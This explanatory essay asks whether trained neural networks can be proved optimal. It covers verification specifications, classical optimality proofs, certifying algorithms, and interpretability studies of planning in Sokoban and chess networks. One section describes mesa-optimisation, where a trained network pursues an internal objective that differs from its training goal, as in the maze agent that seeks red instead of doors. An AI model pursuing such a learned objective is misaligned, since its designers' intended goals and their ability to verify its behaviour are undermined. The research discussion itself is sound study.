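# Can Trained Neural Networks Be Proved to Find Optimal Solutions? Learned Optimisers and the Limits of Formal Verification

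## What does it mean to prove that a trained network finds the optimum?

An optimisation problem asks for the best of many permitted choices, such as the shortest delivery route or the cheapest way to run a power grid. People have long written procedures for solving such problems, and mathematicians have proved that some of these procedures always find the best answer. In the past decade or so, researchers have also trained neural networks to produce the answers. These networks are often fast and their answers are often good, but nobody wrote down the procedure they follow, so researchers can't point to the step that makes an answer right.

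A *learned optimiser* is an optimisation procedure whose workings come from training. The claim that it finds the optimum can mean several quite different things, and whether anyone can prove it depends a good deal on which one is meant.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats it as a graph of simple operations. A typical node multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, then adds the results and one more constant. These constants are the network's weights. An activation function is then applied to the sum. A very common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A node that computes 2x + 1, followed by a ReLU, returns 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −3. Nodes are usually arranged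 in layers, each feeding the next, and a large network has billions of weights.

Training sets the weights. Write θ for all of them together and f_θ for the network they define. The trainer chooses a loss function L, which measures how bad the network's output is on an example, and looks for weights that make the average loss over m examples small:

(1/m) · [L(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, xₘ, yₘ)]

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent. It starts from random weights, finds the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the average loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. In practice, each step uses only a random batch of the examples to save time. Finding the best weights is hard in general, as Albarghouthi notes, and practitioners settle for good ones. The trained network then runs on new inputs, normally with its weights fixed.

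### A guarantee about training is not a guarantee about answers

Training a network and running it are separate optimisations. Training searches for weights that give a low average loss, while the trained network takes a map and a list of customers and computes a route. Some theorems about training can sound like guarantees about the route. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero for sufficiently wide deep networks, though the required widths are very large. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) proved a similar result for networks of practical size, in which the number of weights only has to grow in proportion to the number of examples.

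Neither theorem establishes how well the network performs on new inputs. The 2018 paper leaves the loss on new data as an open problem. Kawaguchi and Huang found that networks with their guarantee did well on unseen samples from a natural dataset and badly on unseen samples from a random one. The same guarantee applied in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

This is because the average in the formula above has m terms, so a loss of zero fixes the network's behaviour at only m inputs. Suppose the examples are 100,000 delivery problems, each with its shortest route. A network with zero loss returns the shortest route for those 100,000, but the theorem puts no limit on how bad its route for the next problem may be. The weights a computer arrives at may also differ from the best possible weights that a theorem describes. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025), on networks that solve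 differential equations, notes that results about the minimisers of a training problem do not by themselves guarantee the accuracy of the computed network.

### Networks that are optimisers, and networks that contain one

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what follows if training happens to produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap, which its designer optimised to hold water in, is not an optimiser because it runs no search.

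"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimiser and the criterion it optimises for the base objective. If the resulting network also performs optimisation, the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. Programmers do not specify the mesa-objective; it is whatever objective gave good results in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and they lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets a blue door.

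On this definition, whether a network is an optimiser depends only on its internal structure, while whether it is optimal depends only on the answer it gives for each input. A table listing the shortest route for each of a million maps would be optimal on all of them without searching. A network that does search may search badly, or towards the wrong objective. Showing that a network has one of these properties therefore does not prove that it has the other.

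Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimiser is the whole network, not a "subagent" within it. But a network's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions, could also *contain* an optimiser without being one. Imagine a driving network with a single learned search routine, which it uses both to predict where another driver will go and to plan its own route. The rest of the network determines what goes into the routine and what happens to the result. A proof that the search is optimal would therefore cover only the routine, and the surrounding layers could still supply the wrong map or overwrite the answer. The proof would apply to the network's output if the policy itself were the optimiser. Real networks may not have a distinct search routine at all. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a 2022 alignment research programme, argues that we should expect a messy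 stack of heuristics with some search-like parts.

### Networks trained openly to optimise

Many learned optimisers exist because someone set out to train one. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 344 methods in which a network plans vehicle routes. Many build a route one customer at a time, with the network choosing whom to visit next. Others score every possible road link at once and assemble a route from the scores. Some learn by imitating a solver's routes, so they are unlikely ever to outperform that solver. Others learn by trial and error, with a reward for shorter routes.

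Ba and colleagues class all of these as heuristics, procedures that tend to give good answers but do not guarantee the best one. They also found the field's usual tests too easy. On problems chosen to test generalisation, many of the networks did worse than rules as simple as "drive to the nearest customer not yet visited".

Another family of networks trains other networks. In machine learning, "learned optimizer" often means only a network of this kind, which replaces the hand-written rule, typically Adam, that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The idea goes back to work by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2016. VeLO, an ambitious later version, took 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips to train and still failed to carry over to models with more than 600 million weights. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a small update rule in 4.5 GPU-hours on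 tiny image-classification tasks. The rule stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task a million times larger. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a rule trained on tasks of only 160 steps. That rule kept outperforming Adam on a very small language model for 250,000 steps and matched Adam on a larger one, where Adam still handled some of the layers. These results are impressive, but outperforming Adam does not show that a rule reached the lowest possible loss on any of the tasks.

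Hubinger and colleagues call this second family meta-optimisation, because the designers set optimisation as the task. Mesa-optimisation arises when the designers set some other task and search happens to help with it. The difference matters for proof because a routing network has a stated objective, so one can at least define "optimal" for it. Nobody has written down a mesa-optimiser's objective, and someone would have to find it before proving anything about how well the network optimises it.

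### A route with three customers

A van leaves a depot, visits customers A, B and C once each, and returns. The drive takes 4 minutes between the depot and A, 6 between the depot and either B or C, 3 between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 7 between A and C, in either direction. A route is *feasible* if it obeys the constraints, here by visiting each customer once and ending at the depot. Its *cost* is its total driving time.

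| Route | Minutes | Feasible | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot, A, B, C, depot | 17 | yes | 0 |
| depot, A, C, B, depot | 21 | yes | 4 |
| depot, B, A, C, depot | 22 | yes | 5 |
| depot, A, B, depot | 13 | no (misses C) | none |

The *optimum* is a feasible solution with the lowest cost, here the 17-minute route. The table lists each route once because driving it backwards takes the same time. The *optimality gap* is the difference between the returned solution's cost and the optimum's. A network that returned the 21-minute route would have a gap of 4 minutes, or about 24% of the optimal time.

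Realistic versions add constraints and many more stops. In the standard problem that Ba and colleagues describe, several vehicles share the customers, each customer has a demand, and no vehicle may carry more than its capacity. Listing every route soon becomes infeasible as stops are added. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the number of possible tours of those bars is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

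### The claim in symbols

Let x be one problem (for the van, a list of six driving times), F(x) the set of its feasible solutions, and f(x) the network's answer. Let X be the set of problems that the guarantee should cover, and ε ≥ 0 the gap one is willing to accept. The claim to be proved is then:

> For every x in X, f(x) is in F(x), and for every y in F(x), cost(x, f(x)) ≤ cost(x, y) + ε.

With ε = 0, the network always returns an optimum. The condition that f(x) be feasible is necessary because the 13-minute route in the table satisfies the inequality by leaving out a customer.

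The claim must also specify X. In the van example, X might contain every problem in which all six times lie between 1 and 60 minutes. This set is infinite, so nobody can prove the claim by checking each case.

Albarghouthi writes specifications, the precise statements that a proof has to establish, in this same form: for any input that meets one condition, the output meets another. A counterexample is an input that meets the first condition but whose output fails the second. One problem x and one feasible route y are enough to refute the optimality claim if y's objective value is more than ε below that of the network's route.

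Proving optimality is harder than proving the properties that the verification literature mostly studies. The most common of these is robustness, for instance that slightly brightening a photograph never changes its label. Running the network and comparing labels is enough to check robustness for one brightened photograph. Optimality compares the network's answer with every feasible alternative, so checking it for even a single input x requires some knowledge of how good the best route is, which is the problem the network was meant to solve.

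### Tests and guarantees

Testing runs the network on chosen problems and can expose a failure. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) describes a way to do this even when nobody knows the optimum. The tester changes a problem in a way that should not affect the best achievable cost, such as renaming the customers, and compares the two answers. If both are feasible and their costs differ by δ, the worse one is at least δ above the optimum, because neither can be below it. A network that returns 17 minutes for the van and then 21 after the renaming has shown a gap of at least 4 minutes. But a network that returns 21 both times passes, even though its answers are also at least 4 minutes above the optimum, because the test gives only a lower bound on the error.

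A *statistical guarantee* does give a ceiling, but only with high probability and only for problems drawn from a stated distribution. If 1,000 randomly drawn problems all have gaps below ε, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of problems from that distribution exceed ε. The conclusion no longer applies if the distribution changes, say because the firm starts delivering in a new district. Even when it applies, it puts no limit on how bad the rare failures can be.

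A trained network's worst solutions can be very bad even when its average performance is good. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) discusses *optimisation proxies*, which are networks trained to output solutions to a family of problems in place of a solver. The paper's proxies decide how much each power station should generate. Such proxies can have average gaps under 1% but worst-case gaps over 100%, even on the kind of problems they were trained on. For example, if one problem in a thousand has a gap of 100% and the rest have gaps of 0.5%, the average is still only about 0.6%.

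A *worst-case guarantee* is the formal claim, proved for every x in X before anyone uses the network. It rules out rare failures as well as common ones, provided that the problems met in use belong to X.

One can also prove how close a single answer is to optimal, without proving anything about the network. This requires a proved lower bound on the value being minimised, one that holds for every feasible solution to that problem. If no route can take less than 16 minutes and the network returns one that takes 17, its route is at most 1 minute longer than the fastest route, however the network found it. Klamkin and colleagues obtain such bounds from duality, a classical theory, and pass the problem to a conventional solver whenever the gap that the bound guarantees is too large.

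The Korean tour shows that proving a solution optimal can take much longer than finding it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun received the table of walking times on 10 December 2024 and found a tour of 15,386,177 seconds the next day, using a hand-written heuristic. Proving that no tour is shorter took about two more months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time. The tour Helsgaun found in December was already optimal, but nobody knew this until the proof was complete.

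### Optimal for which objective?

Every proof of optimality is relative to a stated objective and constraints. The Waterloo proof uses walking times estimated by a particular piece of routing software. If real walkers climb hills more slowly than the software assumes, the proof is still valid, but the tour may not be the quickest walk. Similarly, a van route with the shortest possible driving time can still reach a customer after closing time if the constraints omit closing times.

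The same holds for a network with an objective of its own. A proof that the maze agent always takes the shortest path to something red could be correct, but it would be no use to anyone who wanted the agent to find doors. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification, and that "the hard part is asking the right questions".

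## How do classical algorithms come with proofs of optimality?

An answer usually has too many alternatives to list, so designers of classical algorithms prove a limit on how good any alternative in a whole group could be. These proofs work in quite different ways, which are easiest to see by working small cases by hand.

### A* search

A* (pronounced "A-star") finds the lowest-cost path through a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way connections (arcs), each with a cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published the algorithm and its proof in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968).

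For each node n that it has reached, A* stores g(n), the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far. It also uses h(n), an estimate of the cost still to come between n and the goal. This estimate is called a heuristic, which is a different sense of the word from the rule-of-thumb procedures of the previous section. The sum

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

estimates the cost of the cheapest complete path through n. A node is open if A* has reached it but not yet followed the arcs out of it. At each step A* picks the open node with the lowest f. If that node is the goal, A* stops. Otherwise it expands the node, which means following its arcs and updating g at the far ends.

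Take a graph with start S, goal G and two nodes between them. The arc from S to A costs 1 and the arc from A to G costs 3. The arc from S to B costs 2 and the arc from B to G costs 3. The path through A therefore costs 4 and the path through B costs 5. Let h(B) = 3 and h(G) = 0, which are both correct, and compare two values of h(A):

| Step | h(A) = 3 (correct) | h(A) = 6 (too high) |
|---|---|---|
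| Expand S | f(A) = 4, f(B) = 5 | f(A) = 7, f(B) = 5 |
| Expand the node with the lowest f | A, which gives f(G) = 4 | B, which gives f(G) = 5 |
| Pick the next node | G (4), ahead of B (5) | G (5), ahead of A (7) |
| Path returned | S, A, G at cost 4 | S, B, G at cost 5 |

An *admissible heuristic* never exceeds the true remaining cost. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is admissible because no road can be shorter. A heuristic that is zero everywhere is also admissible, though it gives the search no guidance.

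Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a cheapest path. Let C be the cost of a cheapest path P from the start to the goal. Until A* stops, there is always an open node on P whose g is exactly right. To find it, walk along P from the start, where g is correctly zero, and take the last node that A* has expanded with the right g. That expansion also gave the next node on P its right g, and the next node must still be open, or it would have been the last one. (If A* finds a cheaper way to a node it has already expanded, it reopens the node.)

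This open node, n, has a correct g and an h that is not too high, so f(n) is at most C. If A* were about to stop with a path that costs more than C, f at the goal would equal the cost of that path, because h is zero there, and would therefore be higher than f(n). But A* picks the node with the lowest f, so it would have picked n instead. The search also has to end if every arc costs at least some fixed positive amount, because then only finitely many paths cost C or less, and A* never expands a node whose f is higher than C.

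With h(A) = 6, the argument fails because A, the open node on the lowest-cost path, has an f of 7 when it should be at most 4. A* therefore finishes the higher-cost path first. Not every overestimate has this effect. With h(A) = 3.5, A* still returns the path of cost 4. If h is never more than w times the true remaining cost, the same argument shows that the path returned costs at most w times the optimum. Hart and colleagues suggested overestimating on purpose when a good path is enough, since the search then often expands fewer nodes.

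Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanPlan* that tests on examples cannot establish that a heuristic is admissible, because admissibility has to hold in every state of every problem, including problems much larger than the examples. They instead prove a local condition called consistency, which requires that h is zero at the goal and falls along each arc by no more than the arc's cost. Adding up these drops along any path to the goal shows that h at the start of the path is at most the path's cost. The bad estimate above violates consistency on the arc from A to G, where h falls by 6 and the cost is only 3. Pereira and colleagues have a computer check such proofs for heuristics that a language model wrote.

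### Linear programming and its dual

A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Suppose a farmer buys x sacks of one feed at 2 euros each and y sacks of another at 3 euros. Every sack contains one unit of protein. A sack of the first feed contains one unit of fibre and a sack of the second contains two. The animals need 4 units of protein and 6 of fibre, so the problem is:

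> Minimise 2x + 3y subject to x + y ≥ 4, x + 2y ≥ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The farmer can buy part of a sack, so there are infinitely many feasible purchases. Two sacks of each cost 10 euros. Adding the protein constraint to the fibre constraint gives 2x + 3y ≥ 10. The left-hand side is the cost, so no feasible purchase costs less than 10 euros.

The general method is to multiply each constraint by a non-negative number, here u for protein and v for fibre, before adding them. The combined left-hand side must not exceed the cost, which requires u + v ≤ 2 and u + 2v ≤ 3. Every feasible purchase then costs at least 4u + 6v. Finding the multipliers that give the highest bound is another linear programme, called the dual, and u and v are the dual values. The addition above used u = v = 1.

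The dual values (2, 0) are also valid, but they give a weaker lower bound. Doubling the protein constraint gives 2x + 2y ≥ 8, so the cost is at least 8. The *duality gap* is the difference between a solution's cost and a proved lower bound. Here it is 10 − 8 = 2, even though the purchase is optimal and its optimality gap is zero. Poor dual values can fail to show that an optimal solution is optimal, but no valid dual values can prove optimality for a solution that isn't.

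McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, prove the general bound in one line. For a programme that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, any dual values u ≥ 0 with uᵀA ≤ cᵀ satisfy

cᵀx ≥ uᵀAx ≥ uᵀb.

It is much harder to prove that dual values with a gap of zero exist whenever both programmes have feasible solutions. But you don't need that theorem to check that a particular pair of answers is optimal. You also don't need to know the optimum to compute the gap, which is why Klamkin and colleagues train networks to output dual values as well as solutions.

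The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, minimises an objective by moving between corners of the feasible region without ever increasing the objective's value. It stops at a corner where it can also compute a feasible solution to the dual problem with the same objective value.

### Gradient descent

The previous section described gradient descent as a way to train networks, but it can be applied to any smooth function f. With a fixed step size, it repeats

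xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1/L)·∇f(xₖ),

where ∇f is the gradient, or slope, and L limits how fast the slope changes: moving a distance d changes it by at most L·d. If f is also convex, meaning that its graph never goes below any of its tangents, then

f(xₖ) − f* ≤ L‖x₀ − x*‖² / (2k).

Here f* is the lowest value of f, x* is a point where f takes that value, and ‖x₀ − x*‖ is the distance from the starting point to x*. For L = 10 and a distance of 2, the bound is 20/k. After 100 steps the value is within 0.2 of the optimum, and after 1,000 steps it is within 0.02.

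*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) gives a full proof. Because of convexity, the tangent at the current point is a lower bound on f everywhere, so a slope measured at one point limits how low f can be at points that nobody has tried. Combining this with the limit on how fast the slope changes gives, for every step,

f(xₖ₊₁) − f* ≤ (L/2)·(‖xₖ − x*‖² − ‖xₖ₊₁ − x*‖²).

Adding these inequalities over k steps cancels every distance on the right except the first and the last, which leaves at most (L/2)‖x₀ − x*‖². The left side is the sum of k gaps, and the last gap is the smallest because no step raises the value. So k times the last gap is at most (L/2)‖x₀ − x*‖², and dividing by k gives the bound.

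A proved bound can be looser than necessary. *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent* (Kim, 2024) shows that the true worst case is L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(4k + 2), about half the textbook figure. A bigger difficulty in practice is that nobody knows the distance to x* in advance, so one needs a separate limit on it, such as a known box that contains x*. The guarantee is much stronger for functions that curve upwards by at least α everywhere. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) proves that each step then multiplies the gap by at most 1 − α/L, so the gap shrinks by at least 10% per step when α = 1 and L = 10.

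Without convexity, the tangent is no longer a lower bound. The function f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has two valleys, one near x = 1 with a minimum of about 0.29 and one near x = −1 with a minimum of about −0.31. Gradient descent from x = 2, with small steps, stops at the bottom of the valley near x = 1 because the slope there is zero. The function's value at that point is about 0.6 above the optimum. The tangent there is horizontal, and the bottom of the other valley lies below it.

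One can usually still prove that the slope becomes small. The smallest squared slope among the first k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so the method comes close to a stationary point, where the slope is zero. That point may be only a local minimum, or not a minimum at all. However, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* also proves fast convergence to the optimum for some non-convex functions. In these functions, the squared slope is always at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current value and the optimal value, so there are no flat places above the optimum.

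### Branch and bound

Problems with discrete choices, such as delivery routes, have no slope to follow. The usual exact method for them is *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases, computes a lower bound for each case, and discards any case whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

The van from the previous section has a 17-minute route: depot, A, B, C, depot. To prove it optimal, note that every route uses two roads at each stop, counting the depot as a stop. Adding up the two quickest roads at every stop counts each road at both ends, so half the total is a lower bound. Now split the routes by whether the van drives directly between A and C, which takes 7 minutes:

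- If it does, the two roads at A take at least 7 + 3 minutes and those at C at least 7 + 4. The depot needs at least 4 + 6 and B at least 3 + 4. Half the total of 38 is 19, so no route in this case takes less than 19 minutes.
- If it does not, A needs at least 4 + 3, C at least 6 + 4, and the other two stops need the same as before. Half the total of 34 is 17, so no route in this case is quicker than the one already found.

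The first case contained both slower routes from the earlier table, which take 21 and 22 minutes. The bound ruled them out, so the algorithm did not need to compute either time.

The bound comes from a relaxation, a version of the problem that allows every solution the original allows and more. In route planning, for example, a relaxation can choose two roads at each stop separately. The chosen roads may not form a route, but every real route can be chosen this way. Software for large discrete problems often lets whole-number variables take fractional values, so that each relaxed problem is a linear programme.

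Branch and bound always finishes if there are finitely many cases, but it may take far too long. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) constructs problems made of m blocks of yes-or-no variables for which every branch-and-bound tree that splits on one variable at a time has at least 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. Thirty blocks require more than two billion nodes. Gläser and Pfetsch (2023) proved in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* that even with more flexible splits, the tree for some problems grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. These results cover every tree of the stated kind, so no rule for choosing splits, hand-written or learned, can produce a tree smaller than these bounds.

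### What the proofs have in common

Each proof starts from an explicit objective, such as path cost or driving time. It also uses an invariant (a statement that remains true at every step) and a lower bound on the alternatives the algorithm has not tried.

| Algorithm | Invariant | Lower bound on untried alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A* | some open node on a cheapest path has the right g | the lowest f among open nodes |
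| Simplex method | the current solution meets every constraint | the total given by valid dual values |
| Gradient descent on a convex function | no step raises the value | the tangent at the current point |
| Branch and bound | every feasible solution is in an open case or a discarded one | the relaxation's optimum in each case |

The lower bound is usually the hard part of proving optimality. The overestimate in A* and the second valley in gradient descent both broke the proof by invalidating the lower bound, although the algorithms ran exactly as before. If a training loss can never be negative, zero is automatically a lower bound, so a loss of zero must be the lowest possible, whether or not the loss function is convex.

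Many useful hand-written algorithms have no such bound. The rule "drive to the nearest unvisited customer" happens to find the van's 17-minute route. But if roadworks lengthen the drive between the depot and C from 6 minutes to 20, the rule still gives the same route, which now takes 31 minutes, although the route depot, A, C, B, depot takes only 21. Helsgaun's far more sophisticated heuristic for the Korean bars had no such bound either. Some algorithms have a weaker guarantee. McConnell and colleagues mention methods for round trips that guarantee a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour through a third place is never shorter than the direct road.

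### Readable code can still be wrong

Being easy to read does not make a classical algorithm provable. The nearest-customer rule is about as readable as a procedure can be, but it has no guarantee of optimality. A clearly written program can also be incorrect even when the algorithm it implements has been proved.

The developers of LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, wanted their code to look as much as possible like textbook pseudocode, which they expected would help programmers avoid mistakes. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) recount in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* that some of the early programs were still wrong. One was meant to decide whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The algorithm was correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent the developers a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it that had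 no crossings. According to McConnell and colleagues, finding the bug took some days. They also report that version 4.2 of Mathematica, a mathematics package, returned 2 when asked to minimise x subject to x = 1 and x = 2.

### Answers that come with their own proof

The LEDA developers responded by using *certifying algorithms*, which return a *certificate* with each answer. The certificate is extra data, such as dual values, that lets a simple check establish that the answer is correct. If a separate program, the checker, accepts the certificate, the user can rely on that answer without trusting or understanding the solver.

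For shortest paths, the certificate is a claimed distance D(n) from the start to every node n. The checker confirms that D is zero at the start, that D(n) is at most D(m) plus the arc's cost for every arc from m to n, and that the two are equal for at least one arc into each node other than the start. McConnell and colleagues prove that if all costs are positive, only the true distances pass. In the A* example, these are D(A) = 1, D(B) = 2 and D(G) = 4. The misled search returned a path of cost 5, but a claim that D(G) = 5 would fail because A is at distance 1 and the arc from A to G costs 3.

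Certificates also help with rounding errors. Commercial solvers for linear programmes calculate with rounded numbers, and McConnell and colleagues cite cases where popular ones failed. But a solver can report which constraints hold with equality at its solution. In the farmer's problem these are x + y = 4 and x + 2y = 6, and solving them in exact fractions gives (2, 2). The matching equations for the dual, u + v = 2 and u + 2v = 3, give (1, 1). A short exact calculation can therefore prove that a fast, inexact solver's candidate is optimal.

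The checker also has to be correct. LEDA has a 330-line program that finds a largest matching in a graph, meaning a largest possible set of edges in which no two share an endpoint. Explaining the program and proving it correct takes more than 20 pages, and Abdulaziz and colleagues estimated that formally verifying it would take several person-years. The checker fits on a page, and its authors had considered it obviously correct, but researchers who set out to verify it formally found that it never tested whether the edges in the proposed matching belonged to the graph.

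A certificate is also useful only if it is short enough to check. A linear programme needs one dual value per constraint. No known kind of certificate is short for every delivery-routing problem. A finished branch-and-bound tree proves that a route is optimal, but the checker has to go through every node, and there can be billions.

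## Do trained networks carry out optimisation internally?

Hart and colleagues could prove that A* works because they had written down its steps. Training a network produces weights without a list of steps, so anyone who wants a similar proof must first work out what the network does. Researchers have made the most progress on this with a small network that plays a puzzle game.

### The Sokoban network

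In Sokoban, a player on a grid pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board whose outer squares are all walls.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. It represents the board in 96 channels across three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square. Each layer updates a square by combining the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small grid of weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. The layers run three times before each move, and the channels carry information over from one move to the next. The network learns by trial and error. It receives 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 0.1 for every step. It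 is not given a simulator of the game or a search routine.

Even so, the network behaves as if it plans. It solves 4.7% more levels when it can process the opening position several times before moving.

### Reading and changing the plan

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did well even when given only the numbers stored at that square, and far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets.

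A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the network's internal state to see whether its play would change. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 that offered the same choice for a box. When they edited the state to favour the long route, the player took it in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, and the box was pushed along it in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size worked in at most about a third of cases.

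In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran stricter tests on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the planned direction at a box's square redirected the box in 49% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions, apparently because the network avoids pushes that would leave a box stuck.

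They also explained why the player often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step lowers the score. Making the network wait six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of these early circles. The researchers also retrained it with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. It then waited more, but the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly the same. Plans grew by about 2.0 squares per step during circles and 1.4 at comparable times outside them. This "pacing" seems to give the network time to compute before a push that the player can't undo.

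It was less clear whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the network did not benefit more from extra thinking time on levels where A* expands more nodes. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

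### How the network builds a plan

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found, without using probes, that 59 of the 96 channels store the plan directly. They called these path channels. Most of them represent a single direction. For example, a high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some path channels store moves more than about ten steps away, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

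The network builds a plan from both ends. The first kernels mark pushes on squares next to the boxes and next to the targets, and other kernels extend these marks one square at a time. If a square is marked "push right", a forward kernel copies the mark onto the square to its right, where the box will land, and a backward kernel copies it onto the square to its left, where the box must have come from. Further kernels change the plan's direction, for example from "right" to "down", but their weights are smaller, so plans tend to continue straight for as long as possible.

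Walls and targets add negative numbers that cancel the extension, which stops a plan from running through them. The same numbers let the network backtrack. In one 20 × 20 level, the chain growing back from the target took the wrong branch at a fork and ran into a wall. The kernels that had extended the chain then carried the wall's negative number back along it, weakening the wrong branch until the other one could grow. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85% of the time in the long-term channels and 49% of the time in the short-term ones.

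When two routes compete at a square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon dominates. Cutting the connections between two such channels left both routes active. The researchers found path channels and extension kernels in four other networks they had trained separately, and most of these also showed mutual suppression.

The network sometimes chooses the longer of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues inserted two unfinished routes into its memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose signal was stronger. When the longer route was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. Its usual preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how plans spread, since a short route normally connects to the target first.

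The 2025 paper calls this network a mesa-optimiser and treats the numbers in the path channels as a learned measure of value. It identifies the competing plans and selection mechanism that the 2024 study did not find. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an objective represented inside the system, and the evidence for that is weaker. The training reward penalises every step, but the path channels do not encode the length of a plan. If signal strength counts as an objective, the network can be called a mesa-optimiser, but it optimises something other than its reward.

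### Plans that fade on larger boards

The network's convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but its final stage, which chooses the move, only fits the training size. The researchers replaced that stage with a small probe to test larger levels. In the 2024 study, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 × 10 in both directions. It also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on every larger one, however much computing time it had.

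The 2025 study explained this using a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level. The numbers in the path channels shrank as the plan grew, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a rough illustration, if each extension multiplied the signal by 0.9, about 35% would remain after 10 squares, which may be enough on a small board, but only 1.5% after 40.

Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the channels by 1.2 let the network solve the 40 × 40 level and zigzags up to 25 × 25. Even larger levels failed in the same way as before. At a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and the numbers elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. These results come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked. In the illustration, a factor of 1.2 would raise 0.9 to 1.08, so the signal would grow with every square, and a bad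 plan would become as hard to erase as a good one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in one pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a smaller version does not to test whether its choice of move depends on the move it would play after the opponent's reply.

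To test this, the researchers replaced the network's internal values for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the follow-up move would land made the network much less likely to choose the right first move. The average effect would cut a 50% probability to 13%. A probe could also predict that landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

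Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network also takes account of alternative lines. Cruz traced its look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the signal was faint by then.

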